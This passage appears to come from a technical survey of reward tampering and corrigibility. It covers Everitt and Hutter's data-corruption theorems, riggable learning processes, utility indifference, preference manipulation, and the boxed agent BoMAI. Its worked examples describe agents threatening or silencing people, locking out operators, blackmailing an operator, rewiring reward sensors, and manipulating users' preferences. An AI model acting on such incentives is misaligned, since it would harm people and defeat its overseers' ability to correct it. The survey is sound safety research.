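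The theorem doesn't require the agent's beliefs to be accurate. Suppose the robot wrongly thinks that people answer leading questions honestly. It would then expect a leading question to produce "A" with probability 0.7 and "B" with probability 0.3, so it would value the question at 0.72, the same as a plain one. It might ask the leading question and be misled by the answer, but it couldn't expect that in advance. With the naive predictor, by contrast, the robot foresees the answer "B" and also expects the predictor to update on it as if it were new information.

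### What the theorem leaves out

Everitt and Hutter call the comparison in the theorem "somewhat contrived". A policy that leaves the data uncorrupted usually gives the agent more information about the true reward function, which the agent can use to choose better actions. The two policies then act differently under some reward functions, so the theorem doesn't apply. In particular, it doesn't cover the choice between asking plainly (0.72) and forcing an answer (0.42). The robot asks plainly because the answer is useful, which follows from the value formula.

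The theorem does cover a robot that can swap the labels on the person's answers, so that the record shows "B" when the person says "A", and the other way round. The robot knows about the swap, so it makes the opposite of what the record shows and gets the right object every time. This plan is worth 0.72, the same as honest asking, so the robot is indifferent to this corruption. If swapping the labels saved it some effort, it would have an indirect incentive to do so, and anyone else who relied on the record would be misled.

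Honest data are often the most informative, but Everitt and Hutter note that they need not be. The preference for information can also lead to bad behaviour. Suppose the person refuses to answer half of the robot's polite questions. Asking politely is then worth 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.57, while a threat that always produced the truth would be worth 0.72. The robot has a reason to threaten the person unless the reward functions it considers give enough weight to the harm.

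### Keeping the predictor separate and testing for corruption

Full Bayesian reasoning about the world and the goal jointly often takes too much computation, and engineers like to build systems in parts. Everitt and Hutter therefore extend their 2016 constraint to a separate Bayesian predictor that may treat its data as more reliable than it is. The agent may use a policy only if it expects the probability the predictor assigns to each reward function to stay the same on average.

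In the example, the predictor now gives B a probability of 0.3. A plain question will make it certain of B with probability 0.3 and certain of A otherwise, so the average probability of B stays at 0.3 and the test permits the question. Forcing the answer "B" raises that average to 1, so the test forbids it.

This version of the test has a loophole. Suppose the robot tosses a coin weighted 0.7 to 0.3 to decide whether to force the answer "A" or "B", then makes the object named. The average belief in B is still 0.3, so the plan passes the test. The naive predictor assigns this plan a value of 0.72, the same as asking honestly, although its real expected value is 0.7 × 0.42 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.384. If asking honestly takes any effort, the robot prefers the coin.

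Theorem 28, which states that agents using the test have no direct incentive, closes the loophole with a stricter condition. The average belief must equal the current one separately for every possible sequence of actions and observations. The coin plan fails this condition because the predictor is certain that the person wants B whenever the robot makes B. Asking plainly and following the answer fails for the same reason. The best permitted plan is to make A, whether or not the robot asks, and it is worth only 0.42. The stricter condition removes the incentive by giving the agent no credit for acting on what it will learn.

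Sometimes no policy passes even the looser test. Suppose the robot has read the person's diary and knows they want B, but the predictor doesn't have this information yet. The person will mention it at lunch unless the robot stops them. If the person speaks, the predictor's expected future belief in B is 1, while its current belief is 0.3. Any plan that lets the person speak therefore fails the test, but a plan that stops them, if one exists, passes.

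As a partial remedy, Everitt and Hutter suggest comparing the expected belief with what it would be under some default policy. If the default is to leave the person alone, the expected belief in B is 1 under both policies, and silencing the person fails the test. An integrated agent doesn't need the remedy, because reading the diary has already changed its belief about the goal.

### Scoring the future with present data

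A stationary reward function avoids the problem more simply by ignoring all future data. The agent scores every future with the predictor as it is now:

$$R_{\text{stat}}(x) = RP(x \mid d_{\text{past}})$$

The reward functions discussed so far were dynamic, meaning that they also use the data the agent expects to receive. By Theorem 26, a TI-ignoring agent (one that plans as though it will always follow its present policy) has no direct incentive to corrupt the data if its reward function is stationary. This follows immediately because future data don't appear in the formula.

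This agent doesn't value learning either. The robot's current function scores A at 0.42 and B at 0.30 whatever the person will say, so the robot plans to make A and would gain nothing by asking first.

TI-considering agents, which foresee that new data will change their plans, are worse. If such a robot asks plainly, it expects to end up making A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. That scores 0.384 under its present reward function, while avoiding the answer scores 0.42. Everitt and Hutter warn that such an agent could protect itself from new data by incapacitating the people who provide them, and conclude that designers should never give a TI-considering agent a stationary reward function.

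The TI-ignoring agent accepts new data but wastes effort on plans it later drops. In an example from Everitt's slides, an agent buys a gun and books a taxi for a bank robbery, then sells the gun and cancels the taxi once its designers have taught the predictor that robbery is bad. An agent with a dynamic reward function might never have started preparing, because it could have predicted the correction.

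### Using the data that another policy would have produced

The counterfactual reward function uses future data without giving the agent a reason to corrupt them. The agent imagines the data $\tilde d$ that people would have supplied if it had followed a fixed default policy, and scores its real plans with a predictor trained on those:

$$R_{\text{count}}(x) = \sum_{\tilde d} P(\tilde d \mid \text{default},\, x,\, d)\; RP(x \mid \tilde d)$$

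The real data $d$ matter only as evidence about what the imagined data would have been. Suppose the robot's default policy is to ask plainly. The robot learns from a true answer what it would have heard under that policy, so asking is worth 0.72. It learns nothing from a forced "B", so forcing is worth 0.42. These values are the same as for the robot with a joint belief, but here the predictor can be naive because the imagined answers are honest.

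Theorem 29 states that this agent has no direct data-corruption incentive, whether or not it foresees changes to its own plans. The proof again removes the real data from the value by summing over them. The policy then affects the value only through its actions and observations in each candidate environment.

The design depends heavily on its default policy. If the default robot never asks anything, the imagined data contain no answer, so real answers can't improve the robot's plans. If the default asks the leading question, the imagined answer is always "B", so the robot makes B without asking and expects a value of 1. It hasn't corrupted any data, but it will be wrong seven times out of ten. The robot also can't add a question that the default leaves out. If the person would prefer an object C and the default only asks about A and B, the predictor will never receive that information.

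Everitt and Hutter suggest using either a knowledge-seeking policy or a random one as the default. They acknowledge that the agent needs extra computation, since in principle it has to simulate a second set of data and retrain the predictor on it at every step. In his slides, Everitt rates the stationary design as "simple?" to implement and the Bayesian and counterfactual designs as "hard?" (question marks in the original).

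### Corruption that reinforces itself

None of these theorems excludes an indirect incentive. Everitt illustrates this with a person who meets a group that believes he is the Messiah reborn. He enjoys feeling important and keeps returning, and his values shift towards the group's as he spends more time with them, although he never plans this change.

The report's Example 33 is a formal case with the table predictor and a stationary reward function. One action writes false entries into the table, which give a reward of 1 for taking the same action again at the next step. The agent may first take it for some unrelated reason. By the next step, the false entries are part of its past data, so even a reward function that ignores future data assigns the action a reward of 1. The agent may then repeat the action forever, unless it expects much lower rewards afterwards.

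Corruption that doesn't reinforce itself in this way is less dangerous, because the agent will eventually stop corrupting the data and people can then correct the predictor through the intact channel.

Decoupled data, which describe situations other than the one the agent is in, can help. If the table already gives the corrupting action a reward of 0, the agent may never try it. If the table also gives low rewards to many of the histories that could follow it, and good rewards to alternatives, the agent may stop after one attempt. But Everitt and Hutter point out that one can always define a more powerful action that overwrites enough of these entries to start the cycle again. They leave open how rich the data must be to prevent this.

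### Honest reasoning from false data

An integrated agent can also end up with a false belief that it did nothing to bring about. Suppose the robot's microphone may have a fault that makes it register "B" whatever the person says. The robot gives this fault a probability of 0.1. It asks plainly and hears "B". By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person wants B is now

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.81$$

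The robot makes B. If the microphone is faulty and the person wants A, it makes the wrong object, and asking again won't help. The robot would get the answer "B" every time whether the microphone is faulty or the person really wants B, so the probability stays at 0.81. Even if the robot had initially given the fault a probability of 0.7, it would still have made B.

Everitt and Hutter accept that an integrated agent may prefer histories that look good according to corrupted data. If the only data are a reward signal, a world where the signal is corrupted can fit them as well as a world where it isn't, as in the no-free-lunch theorem. A joint belief doesn't change that. The robot would need another source of data, such as one of the person's friends who doesn't speak through the same microphone.

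The robot's conclusions also depend on its likelihood, the probability it assigns to each answer given what the person wants. In the 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues explain that the agent can't learn the likelihood from its data because it never observes the intended reward function, so the designer has to supply the likelihood. One suggestion is to assume that people act roughly rationally to get what they want, but data the agent has tampered with may not fit that assumption.

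The 2019 version of the paper gives an example of an agent that can get feedback from an expert and from a fool. If the agent's likelihood gives both the same credibility, the agent may consult both and average their answers. It has no incentive to tamper with either answer, but it will still learn the wrong goal.

### What the 2021 paper changes

Everitt and colleagues keep the integrated Bayesian design, which they call "direct learning", and the counterfactual reward function, but not the corruption test. They present both designs as learning processes whose expected result the agent's actions can't change.

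The 2018 theorem compares pairs of policies that act alike. The 2021 paper instead traces causal paths from the agent's actions through the data to its reward. It concludes that a direct learner can have only one kind of goal concerning the data, which is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. This covers the value of information, which the theorem set aside, but it depends on three assumptions:

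- The data affect the world only through the agent's own actions. If a supplier also read the person's answers and delivered parts accordingly, the robot might force an answer to get the parts.
- The intended reward function doesn't influence how the world changes except through the data. Otherwise the data could be useful for predicting the world as well as for learning the goal.
- The reward doesn't depend on the data themselves. A robot whose goal was to be told "B" would have a reason to force that answer.

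Everitt and colleagues consider this guarantee somewhat weaker than the one for TI-ignoring agents that use their present reward function, because a direct learner might forcefully interrogate its user. It may also ignore a correction that it judges uninformative, which is serious if its likelihood is wrong. They therefore suggest making a direct learner TI-ignoring with respect to changes in its own learning process. If the learning went wrong, the agent would then have no incentive to stop the user from replacing the process with one that always returned the current reward function.

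Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the 2018 report in the Alignment Newsletter and called the integrated Bayesian agent "the clear winner" among the report's designs. The only downside he saw was the amount of computation it needs, which he thought would be a bottleneck for the other designs too. His ranking seems right as a comparison of incentives, since the stationary agent doesn't value learning and the corruption test can forbid learning. But computing power alone would not give the agent a correct likelihood or data from which it could detect a fault.

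Shah worried that such guarantees depend heavily on how the situation is modeled. For example, when he wakes up refreshed and more capable of intellectual work, one could say either that his policy has changed or that his policy is fixed and takes his tiredness as an input.

The same ambiguity affects the third step of Theorem 27's proof, which treats the true reward function as a fact that the agent's policy can't change. Suppose the robot talks the person into wanting B. A designer could model what the person then says as corrupted data about the original wish, and persuasion would be worth at most 0.42 to the robot. But if the designer counts the new wish as the true one, persuading the person and making B is worth 1, more than the 0.72 the robot gets by asking.

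## What must a learning process satisfy so that the agent cannot steer it?

The proof that a joint belief gives no direct incentive to corrupt data treats the true reward function as a fact that the agent's policy cannot change. Many ways of learning a goal involve no such fact. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, allow for this by defining a learning process very loosely. It is any rule $\rho$ that gives each candidate reward function $R$ a probability after every complete history $h$. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value:

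$$V(\pi) = \sum_h \xi(h \mid \pi) \sum_R \rho(R \mid h)\, R(h)$$

Like Dewey's value learners, this agent scores each history with the beliefs it will have when that history ends. But the definition of a learning process doesn't require those beliefs to come from evidence. A rule that has the agent write down a reward function and then adopt it also counts.

Other bad rules look sensible. *learning and manipulating learning*, a blog post that introduces the paper, describes an AI system that must find out whether people prefer cake or death. It meets two guards, one who lies and one who tells the truth. Its rule is to investigate until it is 99% sure which guard is truthful, then accept that guard's answer. Suppose it is 98% sure, expects the truthful guard to say "cake", and would find death easier to provide. It then does better to stop investigating, or to take control of the truthful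 guard and force the answer "death". It can do this at any time before its confidence reaches 99%, because its goal doesn't change until then.

### A child who asks for career advice

The paper's running example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever reward function the parent names. The banker function is easier to satisfy, so it yields 10, while the doctor function yields 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it chooses its reward function by choosing whom to ask.

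Armstrong and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on a small grid based on this example. Money lies one square north of the start and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The money gives a reward of 10 under the banker function, and the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 under the doctor function. An agent that has asked neither parent gives each function a probability of 1/2. The researchers treated the mother's answer as the correct one and compared each agent with one that always pursued the function she would name.

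| Parents' answers | What the agent does | Value it expects | True value | Value for the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known) | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (known) | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each equally likely | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

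In the first case, the agent walks to the mother and back to hear an answer it could already predict, because its rule makes it certain of the banker function only once she has spoken. Going straight to the money would yield 9.9 instead of 9.5 under the banker function, and −0.1 instead of −0.5 under the doctor function. The agent gives up reward under both functions to steer its goal towards the easier one.

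In the second case, the agent refuses to learn. It knows that either parent would say "doctor", but as long as it doesn't ask, half of its weight stays on the banker function. It therefore takes the money and credits itself with 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9.

When the answers are independent, the agent cannot steer towards "banker". It asks the father because he is closer, and half the time he disagrees with the mother.

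### Unriggable and uninfluenceable processes

A learning process is unriggable if the agent cannot shift the average reward function it will end up with. Formally, after any partial history $h_m$, the sum

$$\sum_h \xi(h \mid h_m, \pi) \sum_R \rho(R \mid h)\, R$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$. This is the martingale property from the first section, applied to goals.

A process is uninfluenceable if the environment determines the reward function, perhaps with some randomness, and the agent only learns which environment it is in. There must be a rule $\eta$ that gives each reward function a probability in each environment $\nu$, such that for every complete history

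$$\rho(R \mid h) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\, \eta(R \mid \nu)$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Averaging the last equation over the histories that a policy might produce gives

$$\sum_h \xi(h \mid \pi)\, \rho(R \mid h) = \sum_\nu \eta(R \mid \nu) \sum_h \xi(h \mid \pi)\, w(\nu \mid h) = \sum_\nu \eta(R \mid \nu)\, w(\nu)$$

The last step uses the law that a Bayesian's expected posterior equals the prior. The resulting expression doesn't contain the policy, so the policy can't affect the average. The same argument works from any partial history.

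Whether the child's rule meets these conditions depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| Belief about the parents | Chance of "banker" from mother, father | The process is |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, with either answer equally likely | 1/2, 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Their answers are independent, each equally likely | 1/2, 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1, 0 | Riggable |

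The middle case is influenceable because no $\eta$ can fit the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of the banker function, so $\eta$ must assign that function to this environment. But a child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain of the doctor function, and $\eta$ cannot assign both functions to the same environment.

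Unriggability rules out the worst of the pitfalls, in which the agent chooses a policy that is certain to do worse under every candidate. Suppose there are two candidates and policy A is certain to beat policy B under both. Then each candidate has a threshold that every outcome of A exceeds and no outcome of B reaches. Unriggability makes the average weight on each candidate the same under both policies, so the weighted average of the thresholds is also the same. A's value is above that average and B's is below it, so the agent won't choose B.

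Riggable processes have no such protection. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if its candidate reward functions can be replaced so that the optimal agent accepts a guaranteed loss under all of them. The replacement must preserve averages between functions but is otherwise largely unrestricted.

### Steering without shifting the average

An agent can still gain by manipulating an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward function is meant to reward a win for its own side. Before the toss, the agent can invert the rule so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Its goal is still equally likely to be "white wins" or "black wins", so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so an agent that wins half its games would expect a reward of 0.5 from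 playing honestly and close to 1 from inverting the rule.

Armstrong found a similar problem in 2015. His condition of conservation of expected ethics required the agent's expected belief in each goal to stay the same whatever it did, but an agent could satisfy this condition and still have an incentive to avoid information. In his example, the agent doesn't know whether cake or death is good. It can make three of one or one of the other, and it will find out which is easier before it acts. It plans to make the easier one, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A reliable source would tell it that the good option is the harder one. If it listened, it would make one item that was certainly good, for a utility of 1, so it avoids the source. The condition still holds because the agent's expected belief that cake is good is 1/2 whether or not it listens.

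Armstrong's remedy was to require the condition to hold given every possible fact, such as "death is easier". An agent that expects the source to say that the harder option is good must then already believe this, so it gains nothing by avoiding the source. Armstrong wasn't sure how to design such an agent, and thought the requirement might be too strict to be useful.

The 2020 paper shows that an unriggable process is equivalent to an uninfluenceable one if the class of environments is rich enough. The class of all deterministic environments always suffices. The new process leads to the same predictions and the same average reward function after every history, so the agent's optimal behaviour doesn't change. For parents with independent answers, the new rule assigns these reward functions:

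| Mother, father | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Banker, banker | $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ |
| Doctor, doctor | $\tfrac32 R_D - \tfrac12 R_B$ |
| Different answers | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ |

If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to say either, and the average of the first and last rows is $R_B$, as before.

Because of this equivalence, the chess agent also has an uninfluenceable counterpart that behaves the same way and inverts its goal. Uninfluenceability guarantees that facts about the environment determine the reward function, but they may not be the facts the designer had in mind.

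### What the message would have been

Armstrong and colleagues explain how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, using the example of an envelope containing a message that specifies the agent's reward function. If the agent has to maximise the reward function someone wrote down an hour ago, it can't change the message. If it has to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the message itself. But if its goal is what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, writing its own message doesn't help, because that message carries no information about what would have been there.

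Like the counterfactual reward function in the previous section, the general construction relies on a default policy $\pi_0$, whose histories in each environment determine the reward function:

$$\eta(R \mid \nu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \nu)\, \rho(R \mid h)$$

On the grid, the comparison agent's default policy was to walk to the mother.

Besides choosing the default policy, the designer has to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" before the agent starts. The construction also limits later correction. Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify the process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable.

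*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates this limit with a robot at a concert. The robot is meant to give wristbands at the door to guests it judges to be adults, and later it serves drinks. It earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. A human checks 1% of guests at random, corrects any wrong decision and penalises the robot by 1. Half the guests are under age, and appearances are right two times in three. The robot gives wristbands to everyone, because that earns 0.99 per guest, while giving them only to guests who look adult would earn about 0.50.

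A counterfactual reward depends on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. The robot then has no reason to hand out extra wristbands and serves only guests it believes are adults. But the staff can no longer control the robot by putting a wristband on someone or taking one off, because the reward doesn't depend on real wristbands.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore propose instead that the drinks reward count only for guests whose ID a human happens to check. The robot doesn't know in advance which guests these will be, and the human corrects their wristbands anyway. This works at the concert because random checks already exist, and a designer would have to find something similar for each new task.

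### Compensating the agent for a new goal

An agent that people can correct might simply not care whether they do. Armstrong proposed this in 2010 for off switches and in 2015 for changes of goal. When people replace utility function $u$ with $v$, the agent's total becomes

$$v - \mathbb{E}[v \mid \text{change}] + \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{no change}]$$

The second term subtracts what the agent expects to gain under its new goal, and the third adds what it would have expected to gain under the old one.

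The operators of the earlier chess agent will install a gentler reward function, which also rewards draws, after ten of its 100 games. The agent wins 60% of its games, so under the old function it expects 6 points from the first ten and 54 from the other 90. If it expects 72 from those 90 under the new function, the compensation is 54 − 72 = −18, and accepting the change is worth 6 + 72 − 18 = 60. Locking the operators out is worth 57, as before, so the agent accepts. It plays purely for wins until the change, then switches entirely to the new goal.

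The agent is indifferent to the change, but it would still lock the operators out if doing so won it one extra game. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) makes a similar point about off switches. If the compensation only matches the reward the agent would expect once people can press the button, the agent may still gain by avoiding that situation. The paper suggests compensating the agent with the reward it would get by avoiding shutdown altogether.

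Armstrong acknowledges other weaknesses. The agent has no reason to maintain the equipment through which people update its goal, and it could build other agents that lack this equipment. It would also sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain under its present goal. Compensation also gives it no incentive to learn what people want. Designers could add one, but that would upset the balance that makes the agent indifferent.

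### Is there a fixed fact about what people want?

An uninfluenceable learning process must learn about a fact that the agent can't change. But an agent that deals with people can change what they want, as the robot in the previous section could by persuading them.

One answer is to score the agent by what people wanted before it acted. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) test this idea on an example in which an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. Bob initially values each showing at −100, but he values it at 100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. A system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time loses 100 once and then gains 100 at every later step, so it converts him whenever it has more than two steps. A system that scores every step by his initial preferences doesn't show him conspiracy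 theories, because each showing would still count as −100.

The system can't change the initial preferences, but they may be a poor guide. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, it will work to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also describe a therapy chatbot that encourages a user's unhealthy patterns of thought because he endorsed them when it learned his preferences, even if he would later have questioned them. Values change across whole societies too, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems tied to people's past preferences will drift further from their present ones over time.

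A counterfactual version would be based on what Bob would want by now if he had never met the system. This allows his preferences to change for other reasons. But after years of use, the hypothetical Bob may have little in common with the real one, who has to live with the results.

Another approach is to accept only some changes in a person's moral judgements. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI system should follow "legitimate" changes, such as those that lead to well-formed preferences, and might ignore "illegitimate" ones. This requires knowing what caused each change. The paper suggests weighting feedback differently to handle legitimate changes, and using training methods that tolerate noise to handle random variation.

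The mathematics doesn't distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. Bob's numbers would also fit someone who dreads exercise but would come to love it, and many people would approve of the system's influence in that case. Carroll and colleagues point out that including Bob's state of mind in the state of the world doesn't help, because someone still has to decide which version of Bob should do the evaluating.

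Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that people have fixed preferences for a system to discover. They cite research in which people prefer a medical treatment when told its survival rate rather than its mortality rate, although the probabilities are identical. Asking therefore influences the answer, and on this view even the child's plain question to its parents could help create the fact it is supposed to reveal. Kanwal and Tran would instead regulate how AI systems influence preferences over time, so that the changes remain coherent, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. The last requirement brings back the original difficulty, because a system that can change what Bob wants may also be able to change what he accepts on reflection.

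A fixed reward function doesn't protect people from influence. A reader's comment on *learning and manipulating learning* imagines an agent that is certain from the start that its goal is to make its teacher smile. Its learning process is trivially uninfluenceable, but it has an incentive to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. The theorems protect the process that selects the reward function, but here the agent changes a person because the result earns it reward.

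The post argues that observable facts don't establish what people prefer without assumptions about how the two are related. A designer can make the agent's goal depend on Bob's preferences last year, or on those he would have had without the system, and the agent will be unable to alter either. But choosing between them is a value judgement. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for agents that can change people's preferences, and found that each either rewarded influence that people might not want or was so cautious that in many situations the agent could do nothing.

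## Can limits on planning horizon or behaviour remove the motive instead?

A designer can also leave the agent maximising reward but arrange for tampering not to increase that reward. A short planning horizon could achieve this when taking control of the reward channel takes time and the extra reward comes later, but it isn't enough by itself. Ring and Orseau's reward-maximiser counts only the reward from its next $m$ steps, and it still uses the delusion box because the box works at once.

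### An agent sealed in with its operator

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a short horizon with a locked room. Its agent, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI works in episodes of a fixed number of steps and counts only the rewards from the current episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the reward for every remaining step is 0.

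Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step by honest work. After 20 steps it could persuade its operator to go out and rewire the reward channel so that it always reads 1. An ordinary agent with 1,000 steps left expects 20 × 0.5 + 980 × 1 = 990 from this plan and 500 from honest work. BoMAI, with episodes of 100 steps, expects 10 from the plan and 50 from honest work.

The episode's rewards are already fixed by the time the operator leaves the room, so BoMAI has no use for power over the outside world. Cohen and colleagues call it "unambitious" for this reason. It can still gain by influencing the operator inside the room. The episodes also need fixed ends, because if BoMAI always looked 100 steps ahead, it would take into account rewards from after the operator's return.

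BoMAI plans with its single most probable world model instead of the whole mixture. To learn enough, it sometimes hands a whole episode to a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator. The chance of this is

$$p = \min\{1,\ \eta \times \text{expected information gain}\}$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that the designer chooses. The information gain measures how far BoMAI expects its beliefs about the world and the mentor to move if the mentor takes over.

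BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. If $p$ is the probability that the mentor leads an episode, the expected gain from that episode is at least $p \times p/\eta$, so the expected sum of $p^2$ over all episodes must be finite. BoMAI could still ask for help infinitely often. If $p$ were $1/i$ in episode $i$, the squares would add up to about 1.64, while the mentor would lead about 7 of the first thousand episodes and 14 of the first million.

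Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI's expected reward per episode eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. BoMAI never has to try unfamiliar actions at random, so it avoids the danger that Leike and Hutter saw in BayesExp, as long as the mentor explores safely.

### Why the prior has to count memory

The locked room makes outside events irrelevant to BoMAI's reward, but BoMAI also has to believe this. One of its models might treat the reward as the number the operator types, and another as the number in a certain memory cell of the computer. If nobody has tampered with the cell, both models fit the whole history, as the distal and proximal models do in Cohen's example of the magic box. If BoMAI acted on the second model, it might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters the cell.

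Solomonoff's prior doesn't reliably exclude such models, because it counts only the length of a program, and a short program can simulate a very large world. BoMAI's prior penalises memory instead. Each candidate program alternates between two phases. Between episodes, it can use unlimited memory to work out what has happened outside. During an episode, it has only $\ell$ memory cells, and its weight is proportional to

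$$b^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < b < 1$$

A model in which the outside world stays fixed during an episode needs cells only for the room. If the episode's actions can change the outside world and thereby the reward, a model must track the outside world too. If this takes 20 more cells, the model's relative weight falls by a factor of about a million when $b$ is 0.5, and by a factor of $10^{20}$ when $b$ is 0.1.

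Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards of an episode don't depend on outside events that the actions of that episode have caused. Their main theorem is

$$\lim_{b \to 0} P(\text{from some episode on, BoMAI's model is always benign}) = 1$$

In other words, for any probability short of certainty, a designer can choose a small enough $b$ for BoMAI to become unambitious in the limit with at least that probability. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

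- The true environment and the mentor's true policy are among BoMAI's candidates, and its prior has finite entropy.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true environment does.
- No information leaves the room during an episode.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.

The proof shows that with a small enough $b$, the most probable model eventually uses no more memory than the true environment. That model also becomes accurate about the results of BoMAI's own behaviour. By the second assumption, an accurate model that uses so little memory must be benign.

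A fuller version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), looks for evidence on the memory assumption. It lists the smallest neural networks that performed above the median on ten simulated control tasks. The widest layer had between 8 and 24 units for tasks with two to four state variables, and 400 and 1,600 units for two tasks with 24 variables. Larger tasks seem to need larger networks, but the last two differ fourfold in width, so difficulty matters as well as size. Cohen and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary. A better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

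In the proposed design for the room, the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum between the layers and a Faraday cage around the outside. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford it.

A severe memory penalty also lowers the prior weight of the true environment. The bound on mentor-led exploration is inversely proportional to that weight, so it becomes very loose when $b$ is small, which could leave BoMAI dependent on its mentor for a long time.

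The theorem gives no date by which BoMAI becomes unambitious, and Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument about the time before then. The mentor can open the door early in a few episodes, which would quickly teach BoMAI that an open door means no more reward. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees directly, to make elaborate plans there. That order seems plausible but hasn't been proved.

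Even a fully unambitious BoMAI aims for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people could correct it by trial and error. For example, if a proposal turned out to be faulty, the operators could spend the next episode asking BoMAI for the best argument against a new proposal.

BoMAI's designers worry more about blackmail. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward, and it wouldn't care about the damage. They reply that BoMAI can affect the world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. But an operator who does nothing also gives up any useful advice BoMAI produced in that episode.

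### Planning for the worst

The pessimistic agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) needs no locked room and can plan far ahead. It selects world models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction $\beta$ of the total. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models.

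Suppose the chess agent is considering whether to rewire its sensor, and it has three models.

| Model | Weight | Reward per step for playing | Reward per step for rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewiring works | 0.90 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rewiring ends all reward | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rewiring makes no difference | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent values rewiring the sensor at 0.91 and does it. If $\beta$ is 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps the first two models. Its worst case is then 0 for rewiring and 0.5 for playing, so it plays. But if $\beta$ is 0.8, it keeps only the first model and rewires the sensor.

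A pessimist avoids exploring, so this agent has a mentor too. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would get. It lets the mentor act if that amount exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that its chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

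Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened. Let $\mu_E$ be a model that agrees with the true environment until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the model's prior weight. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, no observation can favour the true environment over $\mu_E$. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ therefore stays among the models the agent considers, and any plan that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. Leike and Hutter used an environment like this to trap AIXI in a dogma. Here the same trap prevents harm.

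The designers don't have to describe $E$, or even recognise it when it happens. $E$ could be rewiring the sensor for the first time, or holding a piece of paper in front of the camera to test where the reward comes from. But the theorem requires that a program can tell from the history and the next action whether $E$ is happening, within the time and memory limits that define the agent's class of models. It also assumes that the true rewards are always above some positive minimum.

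The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If $\mu_E$ has a prior weight of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $1-\beta$ to be at most $10^{-8}$. Letting the mentor act for a while first can reduce the pessimism needed, because it raises the weight of the true environment and, with it, the weight of $\mu_E$. Cohen and Hutter have no practical algorithm for such an agent unless its class of models is very simple.

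The theorem also applies to beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unknown disaster may avoid an unknown cure too. The guarantee for a particular event no longer holds once that event has happened, even if the mentor or an accident caused it.

The agent can still do better than its mentor. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it takes the better action more than half the time in the long run. Both actions have precedents, so the agent does nothing new by choosing the better one.

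### Staying close to an imitator of people

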